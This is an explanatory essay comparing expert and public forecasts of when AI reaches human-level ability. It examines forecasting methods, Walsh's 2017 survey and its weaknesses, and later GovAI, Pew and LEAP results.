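# Expert forecasts of AI timelines as a guide to public expectations about progress in AI and robotics

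## What is an AI timeline, and whose expectations are being compared?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People in the field commonly call these forecasts "timelines", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the research organization RAND. The ability is often "human-level" intelligence, a phrase with many meanings. Other forecasts are about something narrower, such as a robot that can fold laundry, or broader, such as the effect of AI on economic growth.

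Public expectations about AI timelines do not always match those of experts. Walsh (2017) compared the two in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The experts expected human-level machines decades later than the non-experts did, and he concluded that public expectations "may need to be dampened". His conclusion raises the general question of whether the public should move toward the experts when the two disagree about the pace of progress in AI and robotics.

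### Probabilities and dates

A forecast that pairs several dates with probabilities shows how sure the forecaster is, which a single year, such as 2045, does not. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked each respondent for the years by which human-level machines would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Walsh later repeated the question.

Suppose a forecaster named Ana gives a 10% chance that the machines arrive by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. She therefore puts 40% on the years between 2030 and 2045, another 40% on the 45 years after that, and the remaining 10% on a later date or never. Ben gives the same three probabilities for 2040, 2045 and 2050. The two forecasts would look the same in a headline because they share a 50% date, but an arrival in 2031 would surprise Ben far more than Ana.

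To summarize a group's answers, researchers usually take the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people give 50% dates of 2032, 2038, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045. The mean is 2077, because the one very late answer raises it. If that answer were 2500 instead, the mean would rise to 2137 and the median would still be 2045. AI forecasts are nearly always skewed in this way, because answers can't be earlier than the present but can be centuries after it. The form that Müller and Bostrom used accepted any year up to 5000.

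It also had a box marked "never". That answer can't be included in a mean, but a median can count it as later than any year. If the fifth person in the example ticks "never" and the researchers count that answer, the median remains 2045. If they drop it, the median of the remaining four answers falls between 2041 and 2042. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages and reported them separately.

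Some researchers average probabilities instead of dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Their 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. This average can differ substantially from the middle answer. If three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% and the middle answer is 20%.

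Whatever the method, a single date for a group leaves out two kinds of spread. Each person may be unsure, as Ana is, and the members may disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. A group whose members are all unsure in the same way can have the same median as a group split between confident optimists and confident skeptics.

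Many timelines are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a great war. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, used a different kind of condition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked how likely a milestone was before 2100 and then in which year it would happen, if it did. Someone who answers "60%" and "2060" gives only a 30% chance of the event by 2060 (half of 60%), so quoting 2060 as their 50% date would overstate how likely they think it is.

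### What people forecast

The narrowest milestone is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Murphy and colleagues asked what accuracy the best AI model would reach by given dates on FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Forecasters give percentiles of the score for each date. A 25th percentile of 40%, for example, means a one in four chance that the score will be below 40%. Another benchmark, from the evaluation group METR, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Benchmark forecasts are useful because anyone can check them later. Their weakness, which Sarma and colleagues discuss at length, is that scores can rise faster than skill if developers tune a model to a test or test questions leak into its training data.

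A task is closer to real work. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, wiring a new house and building a payment-processing website from scratch. They called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. That definition treats feasibility as all or nothing, whereas performance on ordinary work tends to improve gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. The date when AI "can do" such a task therefore depends on what success rate the forecaster requires.

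Occupations consist of many tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They counted an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

The milestones that attract the most attention are those for human-level ability across most or all work. Two common names for them are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and neither has a single meaning. Müller and Bostrom coined HLMI to avoid terms that already had partisans, and defined it as a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a "typical human". One expert wrote back that nobody could say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions in which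 most people work. Grace and colleagues kept the name but set a much higher standard.

| Milestone | How much work | Compared with whom | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not excluded | None |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people |
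| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards | Excluded | At most five times the cost of human labor |

A machine could meet the institute's definition of AGI without being able to do physical work. To count as HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, the same machine would need a body, or control of one, good enough to outperform plumbers and nurses. The institute also requires that the system be on sale, and it asks when more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answer is partly a forecast of expert opinion. Sarma and colleagues list other definitions of AGI in current use, based on matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, pursuing complex goals without supervision, or automating AI research itself. They treat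 AGI as a family of related ideas, and HLMI should be treated the same way.

Broader forecasts cover economic and social effects, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, output growth, and the proportion of adults in the labor force. The Forecasting Research Institute has posed an even broader question, asking panelists to place AI on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank as a technology of the decade and electricity as a technology of the century.

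### Why one date can be near and another far

A person can consistently expect some of these milestones soon and others later, partly because the chance that machines can do every task by 2040 cannot exceed the chance for the hardest task. Someone who gives AI a 95% chance of writing excellent software by then, and a 20% chance of wiring a house, can give at most a 20% chance to all human work. The combined chance can be low even when each task is likely. Ten independent tasks that each have a 90% chance of being done have only about a 35% chance of all being done. Real tasks are not independent, since one advance may make several possible, but doing every task is still much harder than doing most of them.

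The other reason is the delay between an ability and its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it reaches ordinary products and workplaces, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electric power was first adopted. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the old delays may be a poor guide. They are still enough to explain how a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

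A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). An economist might see an 80% chance of very capable AI by 2035 and, if it comes, a 25% chance that growth doubles soon afterward. An engineer might put the same two figures at 40% and 50%. Both arrive at a 20% chance of an AI-driven doubling, even though they disagree about how likely very capable AI is and how likely it would be to double growth. To separate these judgments, Karger and colleagues describe scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, including robotics, and ask for economic forecasts under each.

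### Whose forecasts

"Expert" has no fixed meaning in this literature either. Most surveys choose AI researchers and tend to find them through publications. Grace and colleagues, for example, wrote to people who had published in six leading venues during the previous year. Müller and Bostrom surveyed a more mixed group, which included the hundred most-cited authors in the field, a Greek professional association, and participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI. People who attend a conference on AGI may well be more inclined than their colleagues to believe that it is near. Walsh sampled roboticists separately, through a leading robotics conference and the fellows of a professional society. Roboticists work daily with machines that must grip, walk and see, which could give them a different sense of what is hard.

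Murphy and colleagues surveyed other experts as well as technical researchers. Their Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly, started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, many of them at think tanks. Economists study how technologies spread and affect wages and growth, which few AI researchers do professionally.

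The leaders of AI companies differ from all these groups. Their forecasts mostly reach the public through essays and interviews, without the agreed definitions of a survey. They can see systems that outsiders cannot, but they also use their forecasts to raise money and recruit staff. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms investing most heavily often make the boldest claims, so their spending is weak independent evidence for those claims.

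Superforecasters are another kind of expert, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the 60 in LEAP earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services; the rest did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The questions were mainly geopolitical, so superforecasters have proven skill at judging probabilities but, in most cases, no special knowledge of AI. AI researchers know the field but usually lack proven forecasting skill, and Grace and colleagues note that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

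"The public" can mean almost any group of non-experts. Walsh's non-experts were readers of an online article about AI who chose to follow a link to the survey. LEAP has about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken an active part in earlier studies. The researchers weight their answers to match the US population in age, sex, race, income, education and party. This weighting cannot remove every difference between people who enjoy answering forecasting questions and people who do not.

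### Gap, accuracy and cost

Whether the public should move toward the experts depends on three things that call for different evidence.

Expert forecasts can guide public expectations only if the two differ. Only surveys can show whether they do, and only if both groups have the same milestone in mind. A member of the public who imagines a clever chatbot and a roboticist who imagines a robot that can do plumbing can name dates thirty years apart without disagreeing.

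The experts also have to be more accurate than the public, at least on the kind of question at issue. A gap between their expectations shows that someone is mistaken, but not who. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 today, so the evidence must come from shorter-term, narrower predictions whose dates have passed. Even if experts have a good record on those, it takes a further argument to show that they are also more accurate about human-level AI.

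Finally, the error has to do some harm. Walsh warned that people who expect automation too early may underestimate how long society has to prepare, and that inflated hopes can end in an "AI winter", a collapse of research funding after progress disappoints. Expecting automation too late also does harm. Sarma and colleagues observe that retraining programs and stronger unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration, so a government that waits for job losses will start too late. They also describe the harms of preparing too soon, including rules that burden small firms more than large ones and money diverted from present problems.

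These costs fall unevenly, so the 50% date is not always the most useful one. A ministry that needs ten years to build a safety net has more use for the 10% date, because a 10% chance of not having the safety net ready in time may already justify starting.

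## Why did a 2017 survey conclude that the public should expect slower progress?

Walsh's advice about public expectations came from a survey he ran to check a forecast about jobs. *The Future of Employment* (2013), a widely reported Oxford study by Frey and Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. That figure depended on a list of 70 occupations that a few people had sorted by hand. Walsh asked much larger groups to sort the same list, and at the end he asked them when human-level machines would arrive.

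### Seventy occupations sorted by hand

Frey and Osborne started with 903 occupations from a US Labor Department database. They merged some and dropped others that lacked data, leaving 702. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled the 70 they felt most confident about as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data. Thirty-seven of the 70 met that standard.

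A computer program then extended these judgments to the full list. It used nine ratings of each occupation, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or negotiation the work requires. Frey and Osborne chose these ratings because they expected handling irregular objects, creativity and social skill to remain difficult for machines the longest. The program learned from the 70 labeled examples which ratings went with which label, then gave every occupation a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of employment. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines might take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not commit to a date.

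To test the program, they trained it on a random half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It did well, so the labels must have followed a consistent pattern. They could still have been wrong, because people might consistently misjudge creative jobs in the same way. Walsh pointed out that the whole forecast depended on the hand labeling, and that nobody had a "gold standard" of occupations truly at risk to check the labels against.

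### The survey and its results

The survey ran from January 20 to February 5, 2017. The 200 AI experts were authors from two selective conferences, AAAI in 2015 and IJCAI in 2011. The 101 robotics experts were authors from the 2016 ICRA conference and fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. Walsh sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied. The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news site where academics write for a general audience.

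Everyone went through the 70 occupations in batches of ten and marked those likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. The first batch held the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's program rated most at risk and the five it rated least at risk. Later batches were less clear-cut. Walsh hoped an easy start would keep people from giving up.

The eighth and last question repeated the one from Müller and Bostrom's poll and used the same definition of HLMI, a computer able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, choosing each time from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

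| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 101 | 200 | 548 |
| Occupations at risk, mean (out of 70) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Occupations at risk, median | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| 10% chance of HLMI, median date | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of HLMI, median date | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% chance of HLMI, median date | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The experts gave later dates than the readers at every probability, by more than two decades at 50% and about half a century at 90%. They also marked somewhat fewer occupations as at risk. The readers marked 52% of the list, the AI experts 44% and the roboticists 41%. The difference between readers and experts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about half to two-thirds as large as the typical spread of answers within a group, so many experts marked more occupations than the average reader did.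 The difference between the two groups of experts could be due to chance.

Experts and readers disagreed most about professional work. Only 12% of the experts thought machines were likely to take over the job of economist within two decades, compared with 39% of the readers. For electrical engineers the figures were 6% and 33%, for civil engineers 6% and 30%, and for technical writers 31% and 54%. For lawyers, physicians and surgeons, the gaps were around 20 percentage points.

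Walsh sided with the experts on these jobs, partly because American government statisticians expected all four of the occupations with the largest gaps to grow over the next decade. This is weak evidence, because experts and readers disagreed about whether a breakthrough was coming. As Frey and Osborne had already explained, the government projections assume a normal pace of technological change and leave out breakthroughs.

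The readers' median of 37 occupations equals the number that Frey and Osborne had marked as automatable. The match may be a coincidence, since the readers could have picked different occupations and the questions differed. Walsh asked about the next two decades, while the original labelers had judged what current equipment could do. But the original labelers were economists and machine-learning researchers, so on this count the readers agreed with one group of experts while disagreeing with another.

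### Two earlier polls of experts

The dates for human-level machines also depend on which experts are surveyed. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The first two are close to the dates Walsh's readers gave and far earlier than those his experts gave. Walsh would have found almost no gap at 50% if he had compared his readers with Müller and Bostrom's experts.

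Walsh thought that the earlier poll had the wrong mix of people. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, a field that tries to build general intelligence directly. Most AI research aims at narrower tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. The AGI researchers probably lean toward early dates, and they also had the highest response rate, with about 65% of those invited replying, compared with 31% across all groups.

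Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group, so readers can check how much this mattered. The 50% date was 2040 for the AGI group, 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both the Greek professional association and the most-cited authors. Leaving out the AGI group would therefore have made the overall date about ten years later, around 2050. Walsh's AI experts said 2061, so the surplus of AGI researchers explains roughly half of the difference between the two polls.

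Some of the remaining difference may come from "never" answers, which Walsh's curves include and Müller and Bostrom's medians do not. At the 90% level, 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would have moved the median from the 50th to the 60th percentile of the dated answers. At the 50% level, only about 4% ticked "never", so the effect would have been small.

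Walsh's choice of conferences may also have affected his results. One was held in 2011, before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had transformed the field, and he did not sample NeurIPS or ICML, the main machine learning conferences. He had considered that recent advances in deep learning might lead experts to give earlier dates. His respondents gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's, but the two samples differed too much for this to show that researchers had become more cautious.

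Neither poll provides much evidence about the experts who did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They worried that other skeptics had also stayed away, so they pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter. Walsh reports no response rate for his experts and no similar check.

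Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, shared Walsh's suspicion of the 2012–13 poll and ran his own in March 2016. AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, summarizes the poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent one question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers recognized for a long record of important work, and 80 replied. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

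Etzioni presented these answers as a correction to Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that the two polls agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had also thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level machines to become even 50% likely, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had himself answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

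Etzioni's poll could not refute Müller and Bostrom's earlier one. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2300, so his results are consistent with Müller and Bostrom's dates as well as Walsh's. Walsh also found it hard to draw conclusions from the poll. He observed that the answers resembled Müller and Bostrom's if the question was read as asking for the date by which HLMI was 90% likely, but nobody knows how sure the Fellows thought they had to be before naming a date.

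### From later dates to lower expectations

Walsh's survey measured what people expected, so his advice about what they should expect also depends on premises the survey did not test.

| Step in the argument | Support in the study |
|---|---|
| Experts expect human-level machines later than the public does | Tested, with readers of one article standing in for the public |
| Experts are more likely to be right, because they know the technical obstacles | Assumed |
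| Inflated public hopes have led to collapses in research funding | Assumed, from the history of AI |
| The public should therefore expect slower progress | Inferred from the steps above |
| Society may have more time to prepare than the public fears | Inferred from the experts' later dates and their presumed accuracy |

The argument depends most on the experts being right. Walsh wrote that machines still had fundamental trouble with manipulating objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language. AI researchers knew more about these problems than the average reader of a news site, but the questionnaire did not ask them which obstacles they had in mind or how long they expected each to last. They could also know that a problem was hard without knowing when someone would solve it. ChatGPT, which could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, came out less than six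 years after the survey.

Walsh found that people who gave later dates for HLMI tended to mark fewer occupations as at risk. This consistency suggests that most respondents applied a general view of the pace of progress to both questions, and it makes random answers less likely. It is not evidence that they were right, because a person who underestimates AI in general will give late dates and mark few occupations.

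The premise about funding concerns the governments, companies and investors that decide how much money AI research gets, and Walsh surveyed none of them. His worry about another "AI winter" may have been reasonable, but it is a reason to lower expectations only if they are too high, because lowering accurate expectations would not prevent disappointment. This premise therefore also depends on the experts being right.

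The experts' answers about jobs imply less extra time than their dates for HLMI do. Human-level machines might be more than two decades further off than the readers thought, but the experts still expected about 30 of the 70 occupations to be at risk within 20 years, only five to seven fewer than the readers did. If the experts were right, economists and civil engineers had less reason to worry than the readers thought, but people in the occupations that both groups marked as at risk had no more time than they had feared. Walsh acknowledged that "a large fraction" of occupations remained at risk in the experts' view.

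### Readers of an article about poker

Walsh tested only one of the premises, and that test has its own weakness because his non-experts selected themselves by following a link in an article he had written. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished the article on its blog.

The article mainly reported that Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was about to defeat four of the world's best poker players. It also mentioned earlier defeats of human champions at backgammon, chess and Go. It described AI as starting to take over in narrow fields, such as transcribing Chinese and beating human pilots in dogfights, and said the list of examples "increases almost weekly". Walsh asked whether computers would eventually take all the jobs, cited Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47%, and invited readers to help improve on it through "the wisdom of the crowd". He also said that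 taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and poker professionals were clearly under threat. Readers who finished the survey could name a charity to receive a donation.

On the whole, the article reminded readers how fast AI was moving, although it also noted that technology creates jobs and that poker with more than two players would take computers a few more years. Readers saw it just before they made their forecasts, and Walsh does not mention giving the experts anything similar. The article may therefore explain some of the gap between the groups. Walsh could have estimated this effect by surveying some readers before they saw the article.

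Self-selection could have widened the gap further, because people who open an article about AI beating humans and then volunteer to classify 70 jobs probably take automation more seriously than the general public does. It might also have narrowed the gap, if people who follow the subject know more about AI's limits than people who know AI mostly from films. A random sample of adults would have shown which effect was stronger.

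Walsh described the site's readers as young, educated and well off: 85% had a degree, 59% were under 44 and 40% earned $100,000 or more a year. More than a third lived in Australia and 29% in the United States. These figures seem to describe the whole readership rather than the 548 people who answered, because all eight of his questions were about occupations or HLMI and none about demographics. Even if the respondents matched the readership, they would not have been typical of any country's population. Walsh at one point accurately called them "non-experts interested in the future of AI", but he labelled them "Public" in his graphs and gave advice about "public expectations" in the abstract.

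The survey is good evidence that one group of interested readers expected faster progress than the experts did, but it is much weaker evidence about the general public. The public may have shared the readers' views in 2017, though Walsh had no data to show it.

### Missing answers and a menu that stopped at 2100

A less important problem in the reporting is that the results for occupations cover only 473 of the 548 readers. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* points out this discrepancy, which Walsh does not explain. The most likely reason is that 75 people quit before finishing the survey. If so, the readers who remained may have been those most interested in automation.

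The missing readers' answers could not have reversed the result for occupations, however. Even if all 75 had marked no occupations, the average for the 548 would have been 31.5, still slightly above the AI experts' 31.1. The dates for HLMI are less certain. That question came last, so anyone who gave up early would not have answered it, and Walsh does not say how many readers did.

The other problem is that the experts' 90% dates, 2118 and 2109, are later than 2100, the last specific year respondents could choose. Walsh calculated each median by interpolation. If 40% of a group had chosen 2050 or earlier and 60% had chosen 2075 or earlier, for example, he would have put the median halfway between the two years. This works only between two dates, and the option "After 2100" has no end date. He must have assumed one or used some other rule, but he does not say which.

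The experts' median depends heavily on how far the "after 2100" answers are assumed to stretch. Suppose that 45% of the experts chose 2100 or earlier and another 20% chose "after 2100". The median then lies a quarter of the way through the "after 2100" answers. If those answers stretch to 2150, the median is about 2113. If they stretch to 2200, it is 2125, and if they stretch to 2500, it is 2200. The survey shows only that the experts' median 90% date was later than 2100. Since the readers' was about 2060, the gap was at least 40 years, and "around half a century" is one of many possible figures. The nine-year difference between roboticists and AI experts is not meaningful.

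The 50% dates are more reliable, because they fall between two years on the menu, but they are less precise than they look. The median AI expert chose 2075 and the median reader chose 2040. If people picked the first year on the menu that was late enough, the experts' true median could be anywhere from 2050 to 2075, and the readers' anywhere from 2030 to 2040. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 45 years. All three groups had the same menu, so it can't have created the gap, and the finding that these experts expected HLMI later than these readers still holds.

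### Walsh's own caution

Walsh worded his conclusions cautiously, writing that expectations "may need to be dampened" and that there "could be more time to adapt" than the public feared. He called it an open question whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created, and he did not use the occupations at risk to forecast unemployment. Müller and Bostrom had been more explicit about the limits of such polls, writing that they aimed to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

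News coverage dropped some of this caution. CIO Australia's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion*, a 2018 news report for technology managers, summed up the study under the heading "More knowledge, less fear". The survey had compared researchers with readers, but it had not measured how much either group knew about AI. The two groups differ in many ways besides knowledge, including whether they had just read an article about a machine winning at poker.

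In November 2018, Walsh's university announced that he expected AI to match human intelligence in 2062 (UNSW, 2018). That is within a year of the 50% date his AI experts had given, but a single year leaves out their uncertainty. More than half of them had put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10% or higher. Expert forecasts have also moved earlier since then. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the 50% date was 2047, as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported, even though their definition of HLMI was much harder to meet than Walsh's.

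## Do experts or the public now expect faster progress?

The non-experts in Walsh's survey were self-selected, so their answers could not show what the general public expected. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put a similar question to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019 in a report for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford.

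The report's chapter on timelines, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, defines HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe averaged the answers as Grace and colleagues do, the public gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers, 35 years later, which is an even larger gap than Walsh had found.

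The researchers' date came from a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Its 352 respondents had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the machine learning conferences that Walsh left out. Their 50% date matched that of Walsh's AI experts, even though the survey's definition of HLMI was stricter and covered every task.

The difference in definitions might explain some of the gap between researchers and the public, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted it because they thought the gap was too large. Yet the researchers' answers changed by more than this gap when the wording changed. They put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* within 45 years, but when Grace's team asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 122 years away.

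Zhang and Dafoe's other reason was a 2017 pilot survey, in which American users of an online work platform gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. GovAI says the pilot used the definition that the researchers had seen. But the wording it quotes, about programs that do tasks "as successfully as the average human can", sets a much easier standard. The pilot therefore can't rule out the definition as a cause of the gap.

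Everyone in the 2018 sample answered the same question, so groups within it can be compared more directly. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50% by 2028, close to the 54% for the whole sample. The gap was wider for 2068, at 73% compared with 88%. A technical education seems to have made people somewhat more cautious, but their forecasts were still far from the researchers'.

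### Researchers' dates move earlier

Researchers' forecasts barely changed over the next few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. The group who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, but it was so small that the shift could be due to chance.

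By late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date in Grace and colleagues' survey was 2047. Researchers' forecasts had moved closer to the public's but were still much later. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in a representative US survey that year, the median adult expected AGI in two years, and both "human-level AI" and superintelligence in five. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing, so respondents who expected AGI three years earlier than human-level AI must have understood the terms differently.

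Other polling suggests that the public's view was stable. In a poll by Public First, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

### Jobs, productivity and machines that think

In two surveys published in 2025, the Pew Research Center asked US adults and AI experts the same questions about what AI would do over the next 20 years. Because the questions were about a set period, they did not produce timelines. The table gives some of the results from *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

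| Expectation for the next 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| AI extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

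The public still seems to expect more from AI than experts do when it comes to the overall number of jobs, as Walsh's readers did. The public was also more willing to believe in machines that think for themselves. Four in ten adults thought this would be possible within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called it unlikely.

The gap on productivity runs in the opposite direction and is the widest in the table. It is hard to see how AI could eliminate a large share of jobs without making the remaining workers more productive, so the two answers make more sense as a judgment about whether AI is good or bad than as a forecast of its speed. On the whole, the public expected the harms and doubted the benefits, and the experts did the reverse. But the experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of truck drivers and lawyers.

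Expecting fewer jobs is also different from expecting faster progress. An expert might think that AI will advance quickly but create as much work as it removes. A third of the experts Pew surveyed thought AI would make little difference to the number of jobs, and another 19% thought it would lead to more jobs.

Public pessimism about jobs appears to have grown since then. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

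### LEAP's first three waves

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to collect forecasts from the same people every month for three years. Earlier surveys of researchers mostly invited everyone who had published in certain venues. LEAP's organizers instead looked for people policymakers would likely consult, and recruited 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy.

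The experts described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* include 68 economists, 54 of them professors, and 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors. Another 76 come from industry, including 20 who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy specialists come from general think tanks such as Brookings and from groups that study AI full time, including Epoch AI and GovAI. The institute compares the experts with the panel's superforecasters and its weighted sample of the public.

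For most of LEAP's questions, panelists forecast a quantity on a given date. They typically see a recent value before giving low, median and high forecasts, and they can explain their reasoning in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far longer than most people would spend on an opinion poll.

In the first three waves, all in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more progress in 21%. In the remaining 9% the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The table shows some of the larger differences.

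| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI accuracy on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches a "technology of the century" | 63% | 43% |

Generative AI assisted about 4% of US work hours in November 2024, so even the public's forecast of 10% would mean that share more than doubling in about six years.

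The two groups' forecasts also overlapped a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 16% more often than chance. If chance means 50 times in 100, that is about 58 times in 100. Knowing which of two forecasts was faster would therefore be little help in guessing which came from the expert.

To test whether careless answers from the public had produced the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress.

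### The 2026 waves

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about longer timelines in its eighth survey wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For one question, panelists estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more in METR's software benchmark. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of this was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

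The three groups agreed much more about the near future. When the survey opened, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The public therefore expected the length to double in a little over eight months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years earlier than the public predicted.

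The experts' figures also imply a slowdown, since their short-term forecast would lead to eight hours by autumn 2027 if the pace held. The superforecasters' figures imply very little slowdown. These are medians of separate questions, so possibly no one held both views. Still, the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about how long the current pace would last.

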